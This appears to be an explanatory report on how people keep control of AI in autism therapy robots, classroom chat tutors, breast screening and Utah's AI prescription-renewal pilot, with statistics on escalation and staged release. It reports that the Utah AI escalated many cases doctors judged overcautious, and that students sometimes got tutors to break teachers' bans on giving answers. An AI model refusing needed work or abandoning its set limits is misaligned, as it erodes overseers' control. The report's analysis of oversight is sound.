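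*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on human–machine interaction, describes an experiment in which people felt the strongest sense of agency when they could choose among many actions and the weakest when only one was available. It also reports that people felt less agency when they ordered somebody else to act than when they acted themselves. A therapist who gives a robot its goals may also feel less agency, though this finding is about giving orders to people, not robots.

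People can also keep feeling in control when they have hardly any actual control. In Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving target while the computer secretly removed part of their error. When it removed a third, they felt more in control than with no help. When it removed 80%, 85% or 90%, they felt about as much control as with no help. They felt less control than with no help only when it removed 95% or more, even though they thought their performance kept improving.

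The joystick software improved movements that people were still making, while the autopilot in the flight experiment openly took over whole steps of the task. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. An earlier experiment that Ueda and colleagues cite found that help can strengthen people's sense of agency even when they know about it. Ueda and colleagues conclude that operators may keep their sense of agency even if they contribute only a little, and hope this will keep them engaged.

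The same finding is a reason for caution about therapy and teaching tools. A therapist who taps a tablet throughout a session may feel fully in charge of a robot that would have behaved almost the same way without her. Surveys of how much control therapists feel can't rule this out, so a clinic would also need to check how often the therapist's input changed what the robot did.

### Supervised autonomy in autism therapy

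Robots can help autistic children practise social skills, but an extra person usually has to control them remotely. Mazel and Matu (2019) explain in *DREAM Lite* that this operator has to choose everything the robot does and says, and must also understand the therapy. Few hospitals or schools can spare such a person. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) calls full autonomy unrealistic and undesirable for now, because a robot will sometimes choose badly and some kinds of therapy require every action to suit the child's state at that moment.

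DREAM, a European research project, aimed for something in between. *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) describes a system meant to lighten therapists' load and give children a more consistent experience while keeping therapists in control. The project's exercises cover imitation, taking turns and looking where a partner is looking. In an imitation exercise, the robot makes a movement, says "do like me" and waits. Cameras and microphones record the child's response, and software compares it with the expected one. The robot then praises or corrects the child.

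A trained psychologist watches the software's interpretations and corrects them where necessary, and the software learns from the corrections. Suppose a boy and the robot are taking turns to point at cards showing their favourite foods. The boy points so briefly that the cameras miss it, and the software records that he did nothing. The psychologist only has to mark the turn as taken, and the robot can choose its own words and gestures. This requires much less input than remote control but still lets the psychologist change the part of the robot's behaviour that matters most to the boy.

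The research version of DREAM still needed two adults, a therapist with the child and an assistant in charge of the robot, although supervised autonomy may have made the assistant's work easier. Mazel and Matu therefore built a simpler version, DREAM Lite, in which the therapist runs the robot from a tablet while sitting close to the child. They also removed the external cameras and sensors, which were impractical for ordinary clinics, but this left the robot much less able to make its own decisions. DREAM Lite needs one fewer adult partly because the therapist now does work that the software used to do, and it is closer to remote control than the research version.

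In an overview of the project, Cao and Esteban report that robot-enhanced therapy could match standard human therapy in the results so far. This is encouraging for the children, but it doesn't show how much work the therapists did or how much control they had. The study that Mazel and Matu describe doesn't show this either. It assigned 68 children in ten Romanian institutions either to three half-hour sessions with DREAM Lite or to a two-week wait. The paper appeared before there were results, and a comparison with waiting can show only whether the sessions help. To find out whether supervised autonomy reduces the adult's work, researchers would have to run the same exercises under both supervised autonomy and remote control, and count what the adult does in each.

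### A robot that learned from corrections

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) counted the adult's interventions in teaching rather than therapy. Children aged eight to ten at two primary schools in Plymouth played a game about food webs on a large touchscreen, in which they had to feed animals before the animals ran out of energy. A small humanoid robot had 655 possible actions, which included encouraging the children, reminding them of the rules and moving an animal closer to its food as a hint.

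At first, an adult chose all the robot's actions on a tablet. The robot learned from these choices and began to suggest actions. The adult could confirm a suggestion, cancel it or choose something else. If she did nothing, the robot went ahead after a short delay, which puts it at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. Letting the robot proceed without confirmation was meant to reduce her workload, because she would need to act only when it was wrong or had missed something.

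Senft and colleagues expected the adult to intervene less as the robot learned, but she didn't. Across 25 children, the number of suggestions she accepted, the number she rejected and the number of actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant.

The adult's diary suggests why. In the first three sessions she cancelled suggestions almost automatically, including some she would have liked to allow. She then began to let more through, although she found the robot "a bit overwhelming", and from about the twelfth session she let it carry out many of its suggestions. By the end she found the robot easy to control and could type notes on a laptop while watching the tablet. Her work felt lighter, but she still tended to block suggestions she knew were good, and the number of her interventions hadn't changed.

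Senft and colleagues say the main problem was that the robot made suggestions too often, which sometimes left the adult no time to judge them. Based on the paper's statistics, the supervised robot carried out about 1,200 actions in a little over three hours, or one every nine seconds. The adult chose some of these actions herself, but she also had to deal with all the suggestions she rejected, which this count leaves out.

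Many of her later rejections may have made little difference to the children. Another 25 children played with the trained robot acting alone, and they discovered about as many links between animals and food as the children in the supervised sessions. Both groups discovered more links than a third group of 25 children, whose robot only gave instructions. But scores on the knowledge test rose by similar amounts in all three groups, so neither the supervised nor the autonomous robot improved learning. The game was also low-risk, so the result can't justify removing supervision from therapy, where one badly timed remark might upset a child.

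The adult was a psychology PhD student, not a schoolteacher, and was the only person supervising the robot in the study. She sat out of the child's sight and had little else to do. A teacher who was also talking to the child would have had less attention for the tablet, and might have let more bad suggestions through or cancelled even more good ones.

### Instructions written before the lesson

Most schools cannot afford one adult per child. A teacher whose 25 pupils are each talking to an AI has to exercise most of her control before the conversations begin.

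In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a chat tool built to let teachers configure how an AI talks with students. In spring 2025, 16 teachers in Washington state used it in 39 middle and high school classrooms. For each activity, the teacher wrote hidden instructions for the AI and an opening message for the students, who then chatted with the AI individually. A teacher might tell the AI to act as a coach, ask one question at a time, give hints only after an attempt and stop when the student has made two points backed by evidence.

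The 77 activities produced 36,162 messages, or about 470 per activity. A teacher could not have approved each of the AI's messages while teaching a class. The written limits mostly kept the conversations on the subject. A language model rated 71% of conversations fully on track, 28% partly on track, and fewer than 1% badly off course. Its ratings matched a human researcher's 87% of the time on a sample.

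The limits did much less to make students think hard. In 38% of conversations, students stayed below the level of thinking the teacher aimed for. The share was 46% when the teacher aimed for strategic thinking, such as analysing an author's argument. The shortfall was about a fifth of a level smaller, on a four-level scale, when instructions had a clear finishing point, but more than a third of instructions didn't have one.

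Bans on direct answers also worked only partly. The AI gave a final answer in 7.7% of conversations when the teacher had written a ban and in 16.2% when the teacher hadn't. The tool's built-in instructions already discouraged direct answers in both cases. When a student asked outright for the answer, the rate was 26.1%, about twice as high as when students didn't ask. A persistent student can therefore get past a limit while the teacher isn't watching. These comparisons are observational, and teachers who wrote bans may have set different kinds of tasks, so the ban itself may not explain the whole difference.

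Teachers could also step in during the lesson. Their dashboard showed whether each student had started or finished, when they were last active and how many messages they had sent. Students could tag the teacher in the chat for help, and the teacher could get a summary of the conversation with one click before joining. In interviews, teachers valued such simple indicators because they helped them see quickly who needed attention.

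Such indicators are good at showing when a student has stopped working. But a student having a long, shallow conversation about the right subject looks busy on the dashboard and has no reason to call for help. Teachers' ability to step in was therefore least useful against shallow thinking, which was much more common than drifting off the subject. Teachers could read the full conversations, but this took lesson time.

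### Who decides which students work together

AI can also help a teacher organise the class, where the students' wishes matter as well as the teacher's. *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) looks at a system in which students practise algebra alone with tutoring software and then pair up at different times, so that one solves a problem while the other tutors. The software estimates what each student has mastered and suggests pairs and tasks to the teacher. Fifteen teachers and ten students ranked 34 ideas for dividing up the decisions. The table gives their favourite ideas for six of those decisions.

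| Decision | Teachers' favourite | Students' favourite |
|---|---|---|
| When to pair up | Students signal that they are ready, and the teacher starts the activity | The same |
| Partners | The teacher assigns partners, and students choose their roles | The teacher decides |
| Task | The teacher offers three tasks, and students pick one | Students propose three tasks, and the teacher picks one |
| Keeping pairs productive | Software alerts the teacher to off-task words | An automated character helps, and the teacher steps in if that fails |
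| Going back to individual work | Software saves unfinished work for later | The same |
| Future pairs | Teacher and students rate the activity, and software forms pairs from the ratings | The teacher forms pairs using data from earlier activities |

Teachers wanted the final say over when pairs started, who worked with whom and which tasks were on offer. They worried about disorder and about students choosing the easiest work. They were happier to hand over monitoring, such as spotting students chatting about video games, and the first attempt at helping a stuck pair. They were less keen on using personality tests to choose partners, and one teacher expected students to give wrong answers on purpose.

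The students wanted control over some decisions more than others. They ranked choosing their own partners last of seven options, partly because they expected friends to distract each other, and ranked choosing a role, the teachers' favourite, fifth. They disagreed with teachers more about who should make the first proposal. They wanted to propose tasks themselves because they felt they knew their own difficulties best. They also disliked the teachers' second choice, which was for the teacher alone to decide when to pair students up.

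The teachers' favourite option for future pairs is surprising because it lets the software make a decision that they otherwise wanted to keep. One teacher still wanted to hear from students and then decide personally, so teachers probably ranked the option highly because they liked shared ratings more than because they wanted to hand over the choice. Participants were also judging storyboards in a video call, not teaching or learning with the system. The students agreed so little about how to keep pairs productive that their favourite there means almost nothing. Yang and colleagues offer a useful list of what to negotiate with a class, but a teacher's preferences might change after a month of real lessons.

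### Limits, suggestions and takeover

The therapy and classroom systems use three ways to keep the adult in control, often in combination.

| Pattern | Attention during the session | Control it leaves | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Little, after some preparation | Aims, topics and forbidden behaviour, but not individual sentences | Situations that the adult didn't foresee |
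| Suggestions the adult can reject | Constant, and greater the more often the AI acts | Each action, if there is time to judge it | Bad suggestions in a rush, and good moves that the AI never proposes |
| Takeover on demand | Little until something happens, then a lot for one person | Almost everything from that moment on | Whatever happened earlier, and problems that give no sign |

Writing limits for the AI takes about the same effort for five students as for 30, but checking its suggestions takes more time the more it does. If half of the 470 messages in a typical activity came from the AI and a teacher needed three seconds to check each one, checking would take about 12 minutes of the lesson. If the teacher instead took over from the AI six times, for two minutes each, that would use just as much time, but the teacher would spend it with students who needed help instead of reading messages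 that were mostly fine.

Suggestions therefore make more sense when there is one child and the AI acts rarely, as in a therapy session with long pauses. They also suit written tutoring, where the LearnLM tutors could edit a message before the student saw it and a short delay did little harm. For a whole class, combining limits with takeover works better, because the teacher can handle in person what the instructions didn't cover.

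Taking over partway through is harder for an adult who hasn't been following the session. A therapist who has been watching the child throughout can take over from a robot at once, but a teacher who joins a chat at the fifteenth message first has to find out what has happened. A summary saves time, but the teacher then relies on the AI's account of the student's difficulty. Takeover can also feel to the child like a punishment or a sign of failure, especially if the adult appears only when something has gone wrong. Teachers could reduce this risk by joining some conversations that are going well.

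### Whether an approval button is agency

Critics of approval screens can argue that pressing a button isn't agency at all, because an adult who spends a session answering yes or no to an AI's ideas is not pursuing a plan of her own. She may reject a question the AI proposes without realizing that it would be best to say nothing and let the child think. The experiment on the number of options lends this view some support, as does the flight experiment, in which people who only pressed the button felt less responsible for the manoeuvre than people who had also chosen it.

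Having to make constant choices is a burden. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that too many controls can disrupt live teaching, and Senft's supervisor cancelled good suggestions because she couldn't keep up with them. An experienced teacher makes few conscious choices while running a familiar routine, but few people would say she has lost control of the lesson. If a tool made her confirm every step, she would make more decisions but probably teach a worse lesson.

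The critics are right about systems in which the button is the only control, but adding more buttons would not help, because the adult's control depends more on which decisions she makes than on how many. Suppose a therapist notices mid-session that a child has had enough of taking turns. Being able to switch the robot to another exercise within a few seconds gives her control of the session even if she hasn't approved any of the robot's sentences, whereas only being able to accept or reject the next turn-taking prompt does not, however many prompts she has approved.

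By this standard, Senft's supervisor lacked an important control, because she could veto any of the robot's actions but couldn't make it offer fewer suggestions. Senft and colleagues recommend giving future supervisors more say over how the robot learns and interacts with them, which could include a setting for how often it makes suggestions.

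## Letting the AI act without approval of each case

A teacher who writes instructions for an AI and then lets it talk to 25 pupils is delegating action, because she does not approve each message before the pupils see it. A clinic does the same when it lets software renew prescriptions. Both must decide in advance what they would otherwise decide case by case.

Suppose a school lets an AI answer homework questions in the evening. The school has to define the task narrowly, for example as explaining this week's algebra, because "helping students" could cover almost anything. It has to set conditions for when the AI may answer, such as only after the pupil has attempted the exercise. It needs an escalation rule that sends a conversation to a person, perhaps when a pupil disputes an answer twice or mentions self-harm. Somebody must also be able to stop the AI, for one pupil or for everyone.

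Escalation works only if someone is available to take the case, and at nine in the evening there may be nobody. Stopping the AI prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. A teacher can correct a poor explanation the next morning, but a patient may have already taken the wrong tablets by then. Delegation (level A3 on Liu and Liu's clinical gradient) is therefore easier to justify when mistakes can be reversed.

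### Setting the escalation threshold

Software can attach a confidence score to each of its outputs, act alone when the score is high, and send the other cases to a person. The table shows what happens as a clinic raises the score required for the AI to act alone. In this hypothetical example, the AI would get 50 of 1,000 prescription renewals wrong, and a doctor spends three minutes on each case it sends on and corrects 80% of the errors in those cases.

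| Confidence required to act alone | Cases sent to the doctor | Doctor's time | AI errors in those cases | Errors remaining overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 100 | 5 hours | 25 | 30 |
| 95% | 250 | 12.5 hours | 38 | about 20 |
| 98% | 500 | 25 hours | 45 | 14 |

Raising the threshold from 85% to 95% adds about 14 reviews for the doctor for each error prevented. Raising it again to 98% adds about 45 per error, or more than two hours of work. The table's figures also depend on the doctor staying equally careful as the number of cases grows. If the doctor corrects only 65% of errors when handling 500 cases, about 21 errors remain, slightly more than with half the workload.

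The interruption rule for warnings works here with small changes. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, H the harm from an error and R the cost of a review. The AI should escalate a case when

p × c × H > R, which is the same as p > R / (c × H).

If wrongly renewing a blood thinner is 500 times as bad as having a doctor review the renewal, and the doctor corrects 80% of errors, the AI should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.25%. For a vitamin whose wrong renewal is only ten times as bad as a review, the threshold is 12.5%. A clinic that uses one threshold for every drug will therefore either send its doctors too many vitamin renewals or let through too many risky blood thinner renewals.

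This works only if the scores are accurate. About 95% of the cases that the software rates at 95% should turn out right, and a clinic can check this only by reviewing some of the cases that the software didn't escalate. Missing information is a harder problem. If the software has no record of a patient's new stomach ulcer, it may give a dangerous renewal a high score.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

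Breast screening is the best-tested example of partial delegation. In MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews, two radiologists read every mammogram for a randomly chosen half of the women. For the other half, according to Lund University, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software marked suspicious findings for them.

A radiologist still read every mammogram. The hospitals let the AI decide only how much human attention each one would get, and no doctor had to approve that decision.

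ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives the earlier results as a 44% reduction in reading workload and a 29% increase in cancer detection. The workload figure gives a rough idea of where the threshold was. If a share s of mammograms gets one reader instead of two, the average number of readings falls from 2 to 2 − s, a saving of s / 2. A saving of 44% therefore means that about 88% of mammograms had a single reader. This design could save at most 50%, because a person reads every mammogram at least once. Saving more would require the software to clear some mammograms alone, which MASAI didn't test.

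The rate of interval cancers is more informative than the number of cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If single readers had missed many dangerous cancers in mammograms the AI wrongly sent to them, the interval cancer rate should have gone up.

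HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction. But with about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 37 fewer cancers with AI to 15 more. Femtech Insider, citing a summary from the company that sells the software, also mentions 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, a result based on even smaller numbers.

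MASAI is good evidence that this particular arrangement is safe, but weaker evidence of why. Radiologists in the AI group had fewer second readings, but they also had the AI's marks and risk scores, and the marks may have made up for some loss from single reading. A hospital that left out the marks or changed the triage threshold would be using an arrangement the trial did not test.

Breast screening also has an advantage that few other delegated tasks share, because many of its mistakes eventually come to light. A missed cancer usually grows, and a Swedish hospital will probably diagnose it. No similar event reveals that a pupil got a confusing explanation, or that a patient has stayed for years on a drug that no longer helps much.

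### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah planned to go further than the Swedish hospitals by letting an AI complete a medical decision. On 6 January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions (Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026)). State law normally reserves this work for licensed professionals, but Utah can temporarily suspend some rules to let companies test new technology.

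The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although its title says "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. It covers all four parts of a delegation. The AI's task is to renew existing prescriptions for 192 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

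Before the AI acts, the patient must prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the label against a national prescription network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It must escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or fall outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

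The agreement sets out a staged release, meaning a plan that loosens human review step by step as evidence accumulates:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
3. After that the AI works alone, and doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

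Published accounts differ on what these numbers count. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) applies the 250 to each class of drug, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, refers to the first 250 patients. The signed text supports the commentary, because it counts patients "processed through the system" and never divides them by drug. But the state can amend the plan in writing, so it may have adopted a separate count for each class later.

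The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so a separate count for each would require 2,250 reviews before release instead of 250. Separate counts would also protect patients on the riskier drugs. The list includes five drugs that prevent blood clots, all of which can cause bleeding. If one patient in 25 takes such a drug, the first 250 patients will include only about ten who do, and doctors could approve the AI for blood thinners based mainly on its work with blood pressure tablets.

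### The early figures

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah published for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of these escalations overcautious.

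These percentages are easier to judge when put together. The table converts them to 1,000 cases.

| | Doctor saw no need for more | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with the escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The doctors judged that 258 cases needed something more, and the AI escalated 193 of them (75%). Most of the 65 renewals it didn't escalate were probably harmless, since a doctor can want a blood test without having found a mistake. But if the AI had been working alone, it would have sent all 65 to the pharmacy. A monthly review of 5–10% of renewals would have caught between three and six of them, after they were sent.

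The 91% may also be too favourable. The reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and they judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. The doctors overseeing Google's g-AMIE also had to rely on information gathered by the AI.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, said the system had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. The figures partly support him. Still, an unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, and loosening the rules to avoid the 87 needless ones would probably let through more than 65 of the others. His office wrote that it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

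Better information could reduce both kinds of error at once. Some drugs on the list, including a common thyroid hormone, are safe only with regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which notes that there is no public evidence that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or doctor's notes. According to the critique, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The AI can ask whether a patient has had the test, but patients forget, and many never learn the result. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to health records a condition of the pilot.

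### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. Their main medical argument was that a renewal is a new clinical decision, because the right dose may have changed, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the treatment may have stopped working. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, board chair Alan Smith also pointed out that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

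The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal before release, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI would have to prove consistently safe before each new phase, and that the board was welcome to review the data.

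This answer works well for the first phase, and it gave the state a reasonable case for continuing to collect data. It doesn't resolve the board's main worry about what happens once doctors stop reviewing every renewal. The board is right that renewals need clinical judgement, but Doctronic is also right, in its proposal, that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. A rushed doctor who signs 40 renewals at the end of the day may ask fewer questions than the software does. Neither side had figures comparing doctors' renewals with the software's.

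### Where the pilot stands

The pilot has moved more slowly than the plan's numbers suggest. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported for the Associated Press that doctors were still reviewing every order in early July and that the company expected to change to full automation soon. It is unclear whether the pilot has since left Phase One, although the state's rules, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, call for quarterly public reports that give the current phase. The agreement's 12-month term was due to end on 24 October 2026, but the state could extend it once. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November, which suggests that the state did so.

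On 22 October the public radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of these figures, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is at most 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which the AI recommended renewal during the first five months. The 72% may cover only patients who reached the medical questions, since many requests could have failed earlier, for instance because the drug wasn't on the list or the photograph was unreadable. If so, Doctronic has relieved doctors of less work than the 72% figure suggests.

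By September, requests had also reached nine times the 250 in the plan. Some patients will have made several requests, but probably not nine each. The doctors were still reviewing everything in July, which is therefore consistent with a separate count for each drug class or a decision by the state to treat 250 as a minimum.

Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its data for the state. Thirteen of the renewals reviewed raised safety concerns, and in each of them both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI.

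Utah's contract with Doctronic lists the rate of agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum, so it's unclear whether 91% or 97% is good enough. The Utah Department of Commerce corrected this in a second renewal pilot, with a company called Legion, by requiring more than 98% agreement in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's five-month rate would not have met either requirement.

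Even a numerical pass mark can let a weaker system through when the sample is small. Legion's system passes the first test if doctors disagree with it at most four times in 250 requests. A system that doctors would agree with only 97% of the time in the long run has about a one in eight chance of passing. The second test, which requires more than 99% agreement in 1,000 requests, is much harder to pass by luck. A system with a true agreement rate of 98% would have less than a 1% chance of passing it.

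In October Utah authorised an AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The health law scholar Michelle Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool substantially once people have accepted it. The acne pilot widens what AI may do in Utah, but it is a smaller step than letting AI renew blood thinner prescriptions on its own, because a doctor still has to approve each case.

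### What 250 cases without harm can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find nothing harmful. The true rate of harm may still be above zero, because a rare problem can easily fail to appear in a small sample. If each renewal has a probability h of causing harm, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no harm in n renewals is (1 − h)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of h at which this probability falls to 5%:

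(1 − h)^n = 0.05, so h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3 / n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is about 1.2% for the 250 cases in Doctronic's Phase One and 0.24% for all 1,250 cases in its first two phases. In a service that handles 100,000 renewals a year, a clean record in Phase One would be compatible with up to 1,200 harmful renewals a year, and a clean record in both phases with up to 240.

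The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every harmful case. If they catch only a share c, the probability that a renewal is both harmful and detected is h × c, and the bound rises to 3 / (n × c). Primary care doctors in the simulation with drafted messages caught about a third of the planted errors. The right-hand column shows the bound if reviewers caught the same share of harmful renewals.

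| Cases reviewed, no harm found | Upper bound if reviewers catch everything | Upper bound if they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.72% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The bottom row shows one serious harm in 10,000 renewals, which might be a reasonable target for a routine drug. Demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 cases without a serious harm. At a review rate of 5–10%, Doctronic would have to process 300,000 to 600,000 renewals before its doctors had reviewed 30,000.

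Later cases must also resemble the earlier ones. They may not if patients with simple needs signed up first, the company updates its model, or the list of drugs grows. Strictly, the count should restart after any change that could affect safety. For the ten or so patients on blood thinners among the first 250, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%, which is almost no reassurance. A plan with a separate count for each class would avoid this problem.

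In the phase when doctors approve each renewal beforehand, reviewers should count the renewals that would have been unsafe without the doctor. An absence of injured patients is little evidence of the AI's safety in this phase, because the doctors block the bad renewals. If all 13 of Doctronic's safety flags came from the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, they amount to more than 2%, and the rule of three no longer applies because it requires a record with no events. A flag may be much less serious than an injury, though. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that in the first months the company rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk".

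Once prescriptions go out before a doctor sees them, the state also needs to know what happens to patients, and a 90-day supply can take three months to cause harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". This is much weaker than MASAI's two years of follow-up, because a patient who is hospitalized has no particular reason to tell the company.

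The AI should be compared with doctors, who also renew some prescriptions they shouldn't, rather than with a standard of zero errors. Utah could learn much more by randomly assigning some requests to a doctor and some to the AI, then checking both groups' health records after six months. Detecting a difference between two small rates takes a very large trial, as the Kenyan study of AI Consult found, but the state could at least measure intermediate outcomes such as overdue blood tests and missed drug interactions.

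### AI tutors that teach alone

Education has moved to delegated action with much less formality. Students already talk to AI tutors whose messages no teacher approves, as in the Washington classrooms where teachers wrote the AI's instructions beforehand.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how well such tutors teach. The participants were 2,383 students, mostly aged 18 to 23, who were practising for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Each student took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, then took a second test of the same kind. The 13 AI tutors were general-purpose language models with little extra software. They planned the lesson based on the student's mistakes, taught by text chat and wrote their own practice problems and answer keys. The human tutors taught by video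 call.

Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers. They improved by 0.6 points less than students with a human tutor, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.2 points less to 1.0 points more. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring are equivalent. When they analyzed the two exam sections separately, they could establish equivalence for mathematics but not for the verbal questions.

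"Equivalent" here means within 4.1 points. That margin is generous because an hour of tutoring adds only about six points, so an AI tutor could lose most of the benefit and still count as equivalent. The measured interval is narrower and rules out a loss that large, but not a loss of about a third of the benefit. The human data are also limited, with 135 tutoring transcripts compared with 1,971 for the AI. The AI is far cheaper, at about seven cents per session for the cheapest model, while the market rate for a human tutor is around $75 an hour.

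The result makes it hard to argue that AI tutors need a person to approve each message to teach exam skills to motivated adults. But no student had a supervised AI tutor, so the study can't show what supervision would have added. The LearnLM trial in UK schools can't show this either, because every AI message went through a human tutor and there was no unsupervised AI tutor for comparison. Comparing the two studies wouldn't isolate the effect of supervision, because their students, subjects and tests were all different.

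Northcutt and colleagues also excluded sessions that students didn't finish, or that showed low effort, very fast answers or frequent switching to other browser tabs. These exclusions make sense for measuring how well a model teaches somebody who is trying to learn, but they remove the students for whom a school most needs a supervising teacher. The study also didn't look for other kinds of harm, such as a harmful reply to a distressed teenager. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it couldn't show whether students retained what they had learned.

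The tutors had no escalation rule either. A student who thought an answer was wrong could press a button to say so and continue, but no person stepped in. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest dispute rate, with students disputing about 11% of its mathematics answers. Some of those students will have been mistaken, but others will have been right and carried on with a tutor that was teaching them an error. A school could catch many such cases by sending repeated disputes to a teacher.

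A school that wants to try an unsupervised tutor can borrow Utah's staged approach without a state agreement. A teacher could approve messages for a few lessons, then read every conversation the same evening, then read a random sample. By the rule of three, if the teacher reads 60 conversations and finds no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be almost 5%. In a school with 500 conversations a week, up to 25 could contain a serious mistake, which may be tolerable for wrong hints in algebra but not for bad replies to students in distress.

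## Monitoring after launch and legal duties

A teacher who reads 60 conversations with an AI tutor learns about that version of the tutor and those pupils. The developer may update the model a month later, and next year's class will ask different questions. In hospitals, a model's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists several causes, including changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment and how staff code diagnoses. Somebody therefore has to keep checking these systems after launch, and the professionals who use them cannot check for every kind of failure.

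### Failures that appear only across many cases

Suppose an AI scribe leaves an allergy out of one note in 2,000. A doctor who writes 4,000 notes a year gets two such notes, probably months apart, and may miss both. A hospital with 100 such doctors gets 200 a year. If the hospital collects these notes, it may find that most came from consultations with an interpreter, a pattern no doctor could have identified from two notes.

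Some failures can't be seen in a single case. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines, among other examples, a risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients because it used the cost of care as a measure of need. The American health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. A doctor looking at one patient's score couldn't see this disparity because there was no other score to compare it with.

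*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while becoming less accurate for one hospital, device generation or patient group. In the table's invented example, an update helps most patients but harms those whose clinic has an older scanner.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 patients, newer scanners | 95% | 96% | 475 | 380 |
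| 500 patients, older scanner | 90% | 70% | 50 | 150 |
| All 10,000 patients | 94.75% | 94.70% | 525 | 530 |

Overall accuracy hardly changes, but errors triple for patients at the clinic with the older scanner.

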